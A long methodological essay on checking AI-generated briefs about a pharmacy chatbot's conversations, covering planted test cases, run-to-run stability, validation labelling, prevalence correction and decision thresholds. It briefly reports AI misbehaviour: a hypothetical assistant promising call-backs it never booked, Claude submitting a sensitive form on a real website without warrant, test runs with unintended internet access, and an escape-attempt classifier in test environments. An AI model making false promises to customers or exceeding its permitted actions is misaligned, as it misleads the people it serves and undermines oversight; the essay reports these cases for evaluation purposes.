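Planting fifty copies of one fault tests the brief only once, because the brief either reports the pattern or doesn't. To estimate how often a brief reports patterns of this size, staff need to plant many different ones. If they plant 20 and the brief reports 15, the estimated reporting rate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 51% and 91%.

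Published tests of this kind are mostly easier than the pharmacy's problem. Laban and colleagues planted each point in at least five of about 100 documents and told the models how many points to list. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 19,476 invented conversations with 20 known topics, and it assigned 94% to the right topic. It assigned 84% correctly on a similar set about inappropriate or unethical subjects. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness, which may have affected both the analysis and the invented conversations. In both tests, Clio formed its own small clusters but was given the correct list of broad topics to sort them into. The scores therefore measure how well it files conversations under known headings, and are weak evidence of whether it would discover a rare topic.

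Planted cases can also make a process look better than it is. If a model writes all 50, they may resemble one another more than real cases would and so form a neat cluster. Creating them by editing real transcripts reduces this problem, since customers' typos and digressions stay in. A good result also applies only to the kinds of fault that staff thought of planting. Staff should remove the planted cases before anyone uses the brief's percentages.

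### Stability

If staff run the same process twice on the same conversations, they may get two quite different briefs. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, measured this by asking eight recent models the same three questions about 100 records of customer feedback, ten times each. One question asked for the top five reasons customers gave feedback. They compared each pair of runs using *theme churn*:

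churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of themes in the two answers, and M is the number that match. If each answer lists five themes and two match, churn is 1 − 4/10, or 0.6. Claude Fable 5 was the most consistent model, with an average churn of 0.62. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 0.88.

The churn figures depend partly on how alike two names must be to count as a match. In another set of runs, a looser rule cut Fable's churn from 0.55 to 0.36, and a stricter one raised it to 0.81. Even under the looser rule, about a third of the themes changed from one run to the next. Splitting 1,000 records among ten parallel calls and combining the results didn't reduce churn. With Claude Opus 4.8, churn was 0.84 that way and 0.77 when the model read everything at once.

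For the pharmacy, a stability test means producing the brief several times and changing one thing each time:

- the seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices, such as where k-means places its first centres
- the wording of the prompt
- the number of clusters
- the order of the conversations
- the model

The order of the transcripts matters because models may favour what they read first or last. In Laban and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's combined score for coverage and citations was 24 when the relevant documents came last and 11 when they were shuffled. *Position* (2025), a paper on analysing clinical transcripts, also proposes redrawing the sample to check whether a finding depends on a few conversations that happened to be in it.

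Staff can then keep general statements that recur in, say, four runs out of five. They should check how often each statement recurs, because high average agreement between runs can hide a lot of variation. In *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro analysed one interview six times. The runs agreed very well on average (κ = 0.91), but each main theme appeared in only 50% to 83% of them.

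Reviewers shouldn't dismiss a rare fault because it appears in only one run's brief. If one of five briefs mentions a false promise of a call-back, they should open the transcript.

A claim can also be wrong even when several models repeat it. *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026) compares three models with human analysts, who found 50 cases of people expressing concerns. The models found 37, 35 and 32. A different prompt narrowed the gap, but all three still undercounted. A firm that compared the models only with one another would have found that they agreed fairly well, and would have missed that their counts were too low.

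Bagal and colleagues also tested a system that answers from a stored list of themes and stored labels for each record. With Opus 4.8, its churn was only 0.10, and when a theme recurred, its count never changed. This stability is useful for monthly reports, but it comes from assigning the labels once and reusing them. If the system had labelled pack-size questions as dose questions, it would report the same inflated count of dose questions every time. Bagal and colleagues do not claim that the stable answers are more accurate, and they acknowledge that rebuilding the list could bring the instability back.

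### A worked review

Suppose a later version of the pharmacy's brief reads:

> Opening hours were the most common topic. Customers asked about doses in 4% of conversations, and most of those customers were worried parents. The assistant booked a call-back for customers who asked for one. Polish-speaking customers had no trouble using the assistant. Slow repeat prescriptions made customers give up on the chat.

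The reviewer splits the sentence about doses in two and checks six claims.

| Claim | What the reviewer did and found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Opening hours were the most common topic | A word count agreed, as did all five reruns. Nearly all of 30 random transcripts from the cluster fitted its name. | Supported |
| 4% of conversations included a dose question | Of 40 random conversations that the model had counted, several were about pack sizes. | Unresolved until people label a sample |
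| Most dose questions came from worried parents | All three cited transcripts did. Only nine of the 40 random ones mentioned a child. | Contradicted |
| The assistant booked call-backs for customers who asked | The cited transcripts and 30 random ones all contained bookings. Matching against the booking system found 50 promises with no request. | Contradicted |
| Polish speakers had no trouble | The brief cited nothing. A Polish-speaking pharmacist read all 60 conversations in Polish, and in 14 the assistant had answered in English. | Contradicted |
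| Slow prescriptions made customers give up | These conversations were shorter than average, but customers didn't write why they left. Some may have had their answer. | Inconclusive |

Someone who had opened only the cited transcripts would have approved the claims about parents and call-backs. The call-back claim would also have passed a check against randomly chosen transcripts, and probably every rerun, since each rerun would use the same summaries. The reviewer can replace that claim with "The assistant promised about 4,230 call-backs but never requested 50 of them".

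The last claim can become "Conversations about repeat prescriptions were shorter than average". To find out why, the chain would have to ask some customers.

### When few people or nobody may read

At Anthropic, the few employees authorised to read conversations can open representative examples from a Clio cluster. These help them understand the cluster, but a reviewer who wants to test its description should ask for random examples.

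The pharmacy could divide the work. Staff without access to the transcripts split the brief into claims and write each one as a question, such as "Does this customer mention a child?" A pharmacist with access answers the questions and returns only the answers and transcript numbers. This keeps customers' messages away from head office, and the answers are more independent because the pharmacist doesn't need to see the brief.

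If nobody may read the transcripts, programs can still return totals. Checking them against the booking system would give 120 conversations with wording that could be a promise and no booking. Staff couldn't separate the 50 broken promises from the 70 harmless mentions, but they would know that the search had found at most 120 broken promises. They could also text customers to ask whether the pharmacist rang.

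Staff can still use planted patterns and stability tests, as long as they write the planted transcripts from scratch. They can also run the same process on a public collection such as WildChat, where anyone can compare the brief with the text. But a process that works on public conversations may go wrong on the firm's own, as the outside groups that studied Claude's traffic found. A second model can trace claims to transcripts that no person is allowed to open, though it will miss some errors and nobody will be able to tell which. The brief should mark any claim that only a model has checked.

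## Measuring accuracy and correcting the percentages

The reviewer of the pharmacy's brief left one claim unresolved, that 4% of conversations included a question about doses. Several of the conversations the model had counted were about pack sizes, and it had probably also missed some dose questions. To measure the error in the 4% figure, people have to label a sample of conversations and compare their labels with the model's. Several research teams have published tests like this, which can't establish the accuracy of the pharmacy's figure but do show how large the errors can be.

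### Tests of summaries and clusters

Tamkin and colleagues report that 96% of Clio's summaries were accurate overall. That average combines 93% for random conversations with 98% for conversations that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged, so the 93% is the relevant figure for the pharmacy. It comes from only 100 conversations, so its 95% interval runs from about 86% to 97%. In a month of 100,000 conversations, between about 3,000 and 14,000 summaries would be inaccurate.

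Clustering adds its own errors. The titles of 99% of the clusters from ordinary conversations were accurate, and about 97% of conversations clearly belonged in their cluster. If summary errors and clustering errors are independent, about one conversation in ten has at least one of them. Claude's 1-to-5 concern scores correlated fairly well with people's own ratings, at 0.84. But half of the 200 conversations in that test had been flagged, so the scores were probably well spread out, which makes a high correlation more likely.

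Clio scored 94% on invented conversations, or 84% for harmful topics. Claude models both wrote and sorted these conversations, so they may have divided topics in the same way. The test is more informative about languages, since accuracy was similar in all 15, from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

Sumers and colleagues report that their raters found 96% of the summaries of single interactions accurate enough for judging harm and 98% complete enough. Zhou and colleagues measured much lower completeness, at most 82% overall, but they counted individual facts. Sumers and colleagues don't say how many summaries the raters read, and some of the summaries came from Anthropic staff testing the system with harmful requests.

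### Tests of classifiers

More recent tests mostly concern models that sort conversations into categories. They usually report κ, the measure of agreement beyond chance.

OpenAI's researchers tested their classifiers on 149 messages from the public WildChat collection, each labelled by three members of staff. The classifier agreed with the staff's most common label at κ = 0.83 on whether a message was related to work, while the staff agreed with one another at only 0.66. This comparison favours the classifier, because one person's mistake has less effect on the most common of three labels. The staff also read a model's one-sentence summary of the earlier messages, so they could have misread a message in the same way as the classifier. Agreement was much lower on whether the user seemed satisfied, with κ at 0.14 for the classifier and 0.20 among the staff.

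Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan*, reused one of these classifiers on 202,590 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,252 people. The classifier sorts messages by whether the user is asking for something, having something done or expressing a feeling. Its agreement with human labels fell from 0.74 in OpenAI's test to 0.55 in this study, although both used GPT-5 mini to do the sorting. The researchers had changed the definition of "expressing", labelled whole conversations instead of single messages, and studied different users. Any of these differences could explain the drop.

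The gap between automated and human figures can be much wider. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) reports that automated methods flagged 72% of the conversations with one university chatbot as related to assignments, while human raters put the share at 7%. If both figures describe the same conversations, the automated methods wrongly flagged at least 70% of those that had nothing to do with an assignment. The human figure probably comes from about 50 conversations, but sampling error can't explain so large a gap.

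Sometimes the problem is the category itself, because people also disagree about how to apply it. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines what AI models do when a user disagrees with them. A judge model agreed with an expert on what became of the disputed claim about as well as two experts agreed with each other. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people agreed only moderately on whether a user's message was collaborative or directive, and the classifier agreed with them less than they agreed with each other.

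| What the model labelled | κ between people | κ between model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Work-related or not (OpenAI) | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Asking, doing or expressing (OpenAI) | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Asking, doing or expressing (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella) | Only one rater | 0.55 |
| Topic (OpenAI) | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Fate of a disputed claim (*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*) | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Collaborative or directive (*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*) | 0.51 | 0.20 to 0.40, depending on the task |
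| User's satisfaction (OpenAI) | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The figures vary this much because accuracy depends on the question, the wording of the definition and the conversations. Calling a system "96% accurate" therefore makes little sense, and the pharmacy has to measure accuracy for dose questions in its own logs.

### Building a validation set

A *validation set* is a set of transcripts that people have labelled so that staff can measure a model's errors. Dubois and colleagues built one for the refusal scanner they developed for cybersecurity tests. One researcher labelled the transcripts. The team considered this acceptable because refusals are fairly objective, but recommends several raters for matters of judgement, such as tone or harmfulness.

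On 400 transcripts, the scanner's *F1 score* for refusal or no refusal was 0.998. F1 combines *precision*, the share of flagged transcripts that truly have the feature, with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score of 0.998 on 400 transcripts means about one mistake. Across all four categories of refusal, the scanner was right 99% of the time, which is about four mistakes.

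This is an excellent result, but it's unclear which scanner produced it. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner's model, then attributes the scores to Claude Sonnet 4. After seeing the results, the researchers also widened their definition of indirect refusal and checked the new version against the same 400 validation transcripts. They give no new score, and one from those transcripts would tend to overstate accuracy on others because the definition was adjusted to fit them.

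To avoid this, staff can improve the prompt on one set of labelled conversations and measure its accuracy on another. OpenAI's researchers chose their prompts and models using 46 messages that they kept out of the final test. In a study of about 4.5 million Claude conversations from April 2025, Anthropic revised its definitions and prompts until Claude agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time. That is a sensible way to develop a prompt, but 80% agreement is a weak standard for anything rare, because a scanner that never flagged a dose question would agree with people on about 97% of the pharmacy's conversations.

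The pharmacy's staff first need to decide what counts as a dose question. "can i take 2 of these at once" surely does, but "do these come in 200mg" may or may not. Two pharmacists could label the same 50 conversations separately, discuss their disagreements and rewrite the definition. They would then label the validation set in random order without seeing the model's labels. If they still often disagree, the definition is too vague, and using a better model won't fix that.

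The staff also have to choose which conversations to label. A random sample is simplest, but a thousand random conversations would contain only about 40 that the model flagged. They can learn more by sampling flagged and unflagged conversations separately. Suppose the model flagged 4,000 of the month's 100,000 conversations, and the pharmacists label 200 of those and 800 of the other 96,000:

| | Dose question | No dose question |
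|---|---|---|
| Flagged (200 labelled) | 105 | 95 |
| Not flagged (800 labelled) | 4 | 796 |

Each flagged conversation in the sample represents 20 in the logs, and each unflagged one represents 120. The model therefore found about 2,100 dose questions and missed about 480, so its recall is 81%. Without this weighting, recall would be 105 out of 109, or 96%. Weighting raises *specificity*, the share of conversations without the feature that the model correctly left unflagged, from 89% to 98%.

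Using a model's own labels to choose which responses to check can inflate its measured agreement with human raters. One published example is *The As-If Machine* (2026), which used a model to code people's responses and had two raters check 200 of them, half chosen partly by the model's labels and half at random. The model's κ with the two raters was 0.91 and 0.80 on all 200 responses, but 0.71 and 0.66 on the random 100. The raters' agreement with each other hardly changed. The intervals around the lower figures are wide, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

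Unweighted figures can also make a model look worse than it is. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two authors checked 300 conversations, 100 each that a model had labelled as completed, partially completed and not completed. One author agreed with the model on 52% of them and the other on 39%. Weighting the groups by how common they were raised the estimated agreement across all conversations to 72% and 81%. The two authors also often disagreed with each other (κ = 0.25), mainly about conversations with no real task, such as one in which a user wrote "Hi" and got a greeting back. A "no task" category might have prevented many of these disagreements.

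### Correcting the percentage

Once the staff know the model's recall and specificity, they can estimate the true share of dose questions (their *prevalence*). Rogan and Gladen proposed the method in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to labels made by language models.

Let p be the prevalence. The model flags some conversations correctly, and these make up p × recall of the total. It also flags some wrongly, and these make up (1 − p) × (1 − specificity). So

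flagged = p × recall + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms with p gives

flagged = p × (recall + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for p gives

p = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For the pharmacy, the flagged share is 0.04. With a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, the corrected share is 0.02/0.78, or about 2.6%. About 2,050 of the 4,000 flagged conversations contain a dose question, so only 51% of the flags are correct. The model also misses about 510 dose questions.

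Even with a specificity of 98%, the model wrongly counts 2% of the more than 97,000 conversations without a dose question. Common topics are under-reported instead. If 30% of conversations were about opening hours and the model had the same error rates, it would report only 25%, because it would miss more real cases than it wrongly added. With these error rates, the reported figure is too high when the true share is below about 9% and too low when it is above that.

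The correction is very sensitive to specificity when a feature is rare:

- If the specificity is 0.99 instead of 0.98, the estimate rises from 2.6% to 3.8%.
- If it is 0.97, the estimate falls to 1.3%.
- If it is 0.96, the estimate is zero, because false alarms alone would account for all the flagged conversations.

Changing recall from 0.80 to 0.70 or 0.90 moves the estimate by only about 0.3 percentage points. The staff should therefore label many conversations without a dose question. By the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use, the best mix here is about 13 conversations without a dose question for every one that has one. Since the mix of errors isn't known in advance, Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten examples of each kind first and using those to plan the rest.

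When a validation study reports precision instead of specificity, prevalence can be calculated more simply, as the flagged share times precision, divided by recall. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report that "expressing" grew to roughly a fifth of conversations in each country. In their validation set of 194 conversations, the classifier's precision for that category was 0.35 and its recall 0.78. This suggests a true share of about 9% (0.20 × 0.35 / 0.78), less than half the reported one. This estimate is rough because the set probably contained only a few dozen conversations labelled "expressing". The researchers call the reported share an upper bound. They found that most of these conversations combined something personal with an ordinary request, such as a list of symptoms followed by a question about a medicine.

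No formula can make a percentage for the phantom call-backs reliable. Suppose a scanner for them wrongly flagged only one ordinary conversation in 400, similar to the refusal scanner's error rate. It would flag about 250 ordinary conversations along with the 50 real cases, so only a sixth of its flags would be right. The staff would do better to read all 300 flagged conversations.

### Combining people's labels with the model's

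*Prediction-powered inference* is a newer method that uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of model labels. Suppose the pharmacists label 1,000 random conversations. The model correctly flagged 21 dose questions, wrongly flagged 19 other conversations and missed five dose questions. According to the pharmacists, then, 2.6% of the sample contained a dose question, while the model flagged 4.0%. The basic method adds the difference to the model's figure for the whole month:

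4.0% + (2.6% − 4.0%) = 2.6%

The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the labelled sample. Each false alarm counts as −1, each missed question as +1, and each correct label as 0. With 24 errors in 1,000 conversations, these values have a variance of about 0.0238. The standard error is √(0.0238/1,000), or 0.49 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.6% to 3.6%.

That interval is hardly narrower than the one the staff would have got without the model. The pharmacists' labels alone give a variance of 0.026 × 0.974, or 0.0253, and the same interval after rounding. The model labelled a hundred times as many conversations, but it makes 24 errors for every 26 real dose questions, so its labels add almost as much noise as they remove.

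A refined version reduces the weight of the model's labels when they are poor. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it as

estimate = people's share + λ × (model's share in all conversations − model's share in the labelled sample)

Setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels, and setting λ = 1 gives the basic method. The best value for the pharmacy is about 0.52, which narrows the interval to 1.8%–3.4%. The staff would have needed about 1,700 human labels to get the same precision without the model.

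Sampling flagged and unflagged conversations separately does better still. In the earlier example, 105 of 200 flagged conversations and four of 800 unflagged ones contained a dose question, so the estimate is

0.04 × 105/200 + 0.96 × 4/800 ≈ 0.026

| Method | Human labels | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's labels, uncorrected | None | 4.0% | 3.9–4.1% |
| People's labels alone | 1,000 random | 2.6% | 1.6–3.6% |
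| Correction formula | The same 1,000 | 2.6% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Prediction-powered inference, basic | The same 1,000 | 2.6% | 1.6–3.6% |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted | The same 1,000 | 2.6% | 1.8–3.4% |
| Flagged and unflagged sampled separately | 200 flagged, 800 unflagged | 2.6% | 2.0–3.1% |

The intervals are approximate, especially the last, which depends on only four missed questions. The uncorrected figure has by far the narrowest interval, but that interval ignores the model's mistakes and so excludes the true value.

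The correction formula performs worst of the methods when all use the same 1,000 labels, because it ignores how common dose questions were in the labelled sample, but it has an advantage when the labels come from a different month. Suppose that in December the true share rises to 5% and the model flags 5.9% of conversations. If the staff reuse October's recall and specificity, the formula gives (0.059 − 0.02)/0.78, or 5.0%. If they reuse October's difference of −1.4 points, basic prediction-powered inference gives 4.5%. Lee and colleagues recommend the formula for this reason. But it works only if the model's error rates haven't changed, and a flu season that brought many more questions about pack sizes could lower the model's specificity.

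### When a new model looks like a new trend

Suppose that in November the pharmacy replaces the model that labels its conversations with a better one. Customers ask about doses exactly as often as before, in 2.6% of conversations. The new model has a recall of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.99, so it flags

0.026 × 0.85 + 0.974 × 0.01 ≈ 3.2%

The figure in the October brief was 4.0%. Anyone comparing the two briefs would conclude that dose questions had fallen by a fifth, and might credit the new leaflets in the branches. With a new model whose specificity was 0.96, dose questions would instead have appeared to rise to about 6%.

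A small change to the prompt or an update to the model under the same name can have the same effect, so the staff need to validate the labels again after either.

Replacing the assistant changes the transcripts, which can also produce a false trend even if the labelling model stays the same. For example, if the new assistant adds a warning about maximum doses to every reply about medicines, the labelling model may start counting questions about pack sizes or prices as dose questions, which lowers its specificity.

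Fiedler studied a similar problem in test scores. Two models answered questions from a hard general knowledge test, and other models judged the answers. The denominator of the correction formula, recall + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J and measures how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones. In biology, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for the answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for those from Gemma 3. Using one set of error rates to correct both models' biology scores could produce a confident estimate that the worse model was better. A low J makes this more likely because dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. The pharmacy's labelling model has a J of 0.78, so a mismatch would cause a smaller error, but the study is a good reason to check error rates before reusing them for another assistant.

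The pharmacy can measure the effect of changing labelling models by running the old and new ones on the same month. If the old model gives 4.0% for October and the new one gives 3.2%, a similar drop in November probably comes from the change of model. If the pharmacy still has its old transcripts, it can relabel them with the new model and replace the whole series. OpenAI's researchers avoided one source of false trends by using the same classifier on more than a year of messages, although ChatGPT changed several times in that period. If none of this is possible, the chart should show a break where the labelling model changed.

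Replacing the assistant requires new human labels, because the old and new assistants can't be run on the same real conversations. Even with labels for 1,000 random conversations from each month, the difference between two months has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points under the basic method, so the staff couldn't tell whether a rise from 2.6% to 3.5% was due to chance.

A trend can also be real but mislabelled. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared people's first three active months with their last three, and the share of "expressing" conversations rose by 13.7 percentage points. They used one classifier throughout, and the rise appeared for 81% of users, so something probably did change. They suggest that people learned to give more personal context, or that newer versions of ChatGPT prompted them to. But the classifier tends to count an ordinary request as "expressing" if it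 comes with personal details, so people may be asking for the same kinds of help as before and including more of those details.

### False differences between groups

The same errors can create a false difference between groups of customers. Suppose English-speaking and Polish-speaking customers both ask about doses in 2.6% of conversations, but the model's specificity is 0.98 in English and 0.95 in Polish. With a recall of 0.80 in both languages, the model reports 4.0% for English speakers and 6.9% for Polish speakers. The chain might then print dosage leaflets in Polish to deal with a problem that doesn't exist. Analysing more conversations would make the false difference look more certain. To correct it, the staff need separate error rates for each language, which require human labels in both.

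*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measures how often model-made labels lead researchers to wrong conclusions. The title refers to "p-hacking", the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. With model-made labels, a researcher can do the same by trying different models and prompts. Using only the models and prompts in the study, a researcher could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed, and hide 98.1% of the true effects.

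Those figures show what a determined or unlucky researcher could get, not what usually happens. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology with some models. Missed effects were more common than false ones. Accurate models and careful prompts did not eliminate either risk, and the risk was no lower for tasks on which human raters agreed well. So even if the pharmacists agree perfectly on what counts as a dose question, they still need to check the model's labels against their own.

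The study also tested 21 ways of combining human and model labels. Using 100 human labels avoided false positives better than using 100,000 model labels. This fits the pharmacy's example, in which the human labels supplied most of the information about the true percentage. The model is still useful because a small human sample will miss many real differences, and 100 random conversations would contain only two or three dose questions.

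The pharmacy's staff can limit the risk by choosing the definition, prompt and model before they look at the comparison they care about. If they try several versions, they should report the result from each. If a difference between Polish and English speakers appears with one prompt and vanishes with another, it probably comes from the labels.

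## Deciding what to do on the strength of a brief

The pharmacy chain's chief executive will probably see only the brief, without the labelled transcripts or the error rates. If the October brief still gives the original 4% for dose questions and leaves out the 50 phantom call-backs, she might reasonably decide, based on it, to order leaflets that few customers need and advertise a call-back service that sometimes doesn't call customers back.

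### From a flawed brief to a flawed decision

The brief's errors would matter less if she opened some of the transcripts, but people who have read a summary often don't look at its sources. Melumad and Yun's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven online and laboratory experiments, with 10,462 participants, on what people learn from such summaries. The researchers randomly assigned people to use either a language model or a traditional web search to research topics such as growing a vegetable garden (Science News, *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*). The participants then wrote advice for a friend and rated how much they had learned. In some of the tests, both groups received identical facts, according to a Science News Explores article of the same title.

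*The Impact of Large Language Models vs Web Searches on Learning* reports that people who used a model developed shallower knowledge than people who searched the web, and felt less invested in the advice they gave. Their advice was sparser and less original, and recipients were less likely to adopt it. In one experiment, the model's answers included live web links, but participants showed little interest in the sources once they had read the answer, and their knowledge was still shallower. So printing transcript numbers beside each claim in a brief may not get many readers to open the transcripts.

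The experiments measured how well lay readers understood everyday topics they had researched, not whether they would catch a false statement. A pharmacist would probably catch a wrong dose that a lay reader would accept, but knowing about medicines is little help in spotting a made-up call-back.

Some evidence from professionals, though not from an experiment, suggests that people who check a model's findings can trust it too little as well as too much. When Anthropic reviewed its training environments, it found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened. The reviewers may have been overloaded, since by spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them.

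Readers can also wrongly assume that a problem didn't occur because none was reported. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that should have blocked help with biological weapons didn't work on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. The Russian-language article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) explains that an internal setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 contractors had 133 million conversations on these platforms, and anyone who looked for alerts from those conversations would have found none. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't consider the platforms.

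A figure can also lose its conditions as people repeat it. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, describes these as 141,006 times that the AI "had open unintended access to the internet". Thezvi had just worked through a 186-page report on the company, so a busy executive could easily make a similar mistake. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked for the missing conditions, including the period, models and types of evaluation the runs covered.

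The pharmacy's 4% could be misquoted in the same way. In the brief, it is the share of one month's online conversations that a model counted as asking about doses. Someone might write "4% of our customers ask about doses" on a slide for the board, which also covers customers who phone or visit a branch.

### Matching the evidence to the stakes

The evidence a firm needs before acting on a brief depends on what it plans to do. If the brief is wrong, the firm loses an hour by reading a few transcripts, but it could seriously harm a customer by cutting off their medicine.

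| Decision | Minimum evidence | Pharmacy example |
|---|---|---|
| Read further | The brief alone | Opening 30 transcripts about call-backs |
| Change the product | A sample that people have labelled | Printing dosage leaflets |
| Act against a person | Someone has read that person's transcripts | Blocking a customer suspected of misusing codeine |
| Publish a figure | A corrected estimate with its interval | Telling the board how common dose questions are |
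| Claim that something never happened | A search by a scanner whose recall is known | Telling a regulator that the assistant never recommended an overdose |

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio's outputs are preliminary and need more validation before anyone bases a decision on them. Before the 2024 US elections, suspicious clusters led to further Clio runs, then to some manual review, and only then, where warranted, to the removal of accounts.

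For a product change, checking usually costs little compared with a mistake. Suppose the leaflets cost £30,000 and are worth printing only if more than 3.5% of conversations include a dose question. Based on the uncorrected estimate of 4%, the chain would print them. Labelling 1,000 conversations at two minutes each takes about 33 hours, or £1,000 at £30 an hour. It gives an estimate of 2.6%, with an interval from 2.0% to 3.1%, so the chain would cancel the order. The check was worth paying for if it had more than a one-in-thirty chance of preventing a wasted order.

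Acting on a confirmed fault requires less evidence than this. Once somebody has read one transcript with a phantom call-back and found no booking request, the chain knows that the assistant can make false promises. The chain doesn't need to know how common the fault is before changing the software so that the assistant can't confirm a call-back until the booking system has done so.

A brief alone doesn't justify action against a person, because a cluster can include people who have done nothing wrong. Besides the spam network, Clio led Anthropic to many accounts that used an identical complex prompt to engage Claude in sexually explicit role-play, and to several accounts that were reselling access to Claude. In each case, a few staff with permission to read conversations reviewed the cluster, and Anthropic investigated the accounts before removing them. Anthropic's rule against acting automatically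 on Clio's clusters alone was meant to protect innocent users.

The staff also needed both kinds of evidence in the role-play case. Anthropic generally doesn't remove an account for a single piece of explicit content, and it removed these accounts because they were coordinated. The staff could see the coordination in the cluster, but they couldn't tell from it what each account had done.

Suppose the pharmacy's brief reports that some customers are trying to get codeine under several names. Of the month's 60,000 customers, 20 are doing this, and a scanner catches 18 of them. It also wrongly flags one in 200 of the others, or about 300 people. If the chain blocked everyone flagged, about 94% of the people blocked would have done nothing wrong, and some of them would be in pain. Reading all the flagged customers' conversations would take about 18 hours. Even after reading them, the chain should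 ask for an explanation before it blocks anyone, since a customer who orders under three names may be caring for three people.

If the figure will be made public, the chief executive's slide could read "About 2.6% of October's online conversations included a dose question (95% interval 2.0–3.1%)". The conditions belong in the same sentence as the figure because people are more likely to copy a sentence than its footnote.

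Claims that something did not happen are the hardest to support. After Anthropic discovered the gap on its contractor platforms, it had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the conversations from the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, an essay on the company's August report, people then read 62 of the others that had high-risk labels and found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help. This is fairly reassuring, but how reassuring depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 would have missed. Anthropic also acknowledged that finding the gap made it more likely that there were other problems it didn't know about.

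When a scanner reads every conversation, the effect of its recall is easy to calculate. If the recall is r and there are K real cases, the chance that the scanner misses all of them is

(1 − r)^K

Suppose the pharmacy's scanner finds no overdose advice in October's 100,000 conversations. If its recall is 0.9 and there were two cases, it would miss both only 1% of the time, so the staff can be confident that there was at most one. If its recall is 0.6, it would miss all of three cases about 6% of the time, so there could plausibly have been three, and if its recall is 0.1, there could have been 28.

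The staff can estimate recall by planting known cases. If the scanner finds all 29 planted cases, they can be about 95% confident that its recall is at least 0.9, because a scanner with a recall of 0.9 would find them all only 4.7% of the time (0.9^29). The chain could then tell the regulator: "Our scanner found all 29 test cases of overdose advice and no real ones in October." That is weaker than "never", but it's true. The calculation assumes that the scanner misses cases independently. If the scanner doesn't work in Polish, it could miss every Polish case, so some of the planted cases should be in Polish.

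Anthropic's recent wording is similarly careful. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder misbehaviour, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. It says the cases "identified to date" had minimal real-world impact, and so makes no claim about undiscovered ones. Casar's office had asked whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents it reported in July were the only ones. It would have been wrong to say yes, because there was a fourth incident.

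### When light checking is enough

If each percentage needs its own 33 hours of labelling, checking a brief with 20 percentages takes about 670 hours, or roughly four months of one person's work. Pharmacists could save time by answering several questions about each conversation as they read it, but a rare topic would still need its own sample.

The fault also continues while staff check it. At 50 phantom call-backs a month, each week they spend on a better estimate leaves about a dozen more customers waiting for a call. The chain could immediately add a line to the chat that says "If nobody has rung within two hours, please phone your branch". Adding it would take almost no work and do no harm if the fault turned out to be rarer than the staff feared.

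Privacy is another objection, since somebody has to read 1,000 customers' conversations to label a sample of 1,000. A sample chosen to include overdoses will also distress its readers much more than a random one. Tamkin and colleagues worry that users may find even Clio invasive, although it shows most analysts only summaries. These problems are a reason to check only the claims that merit it, and to give the reading to the few people who already have access.

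Light checking is enough when a decision is cheap to carry out and easy to reverse, and any mistake would probably show quickly. If the brief says that opening hours are the most common topic, the chain can read 20 transcripts and put the hours at the top of the chat window without calculating a confidence interval. Light checking is also enough for a monthly brief when the chain has already measured the error rates and hasn't changed the assistant, the labelling model or the prompt since. A small fresh sample each month should be enough to catch a large change in those rates.

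Automatic action can also be reasonable if a false alarm does little harm. Anthropic's test environments now have a classifier to detect attempts to escape. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm there ends a test run, which is less serious than a customer losing their account to a mistaken ban. Automatically holding back an unconfirmed booking message would also do little harm if the pharmacy's system made a mistake.

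### What a brief should state about itself

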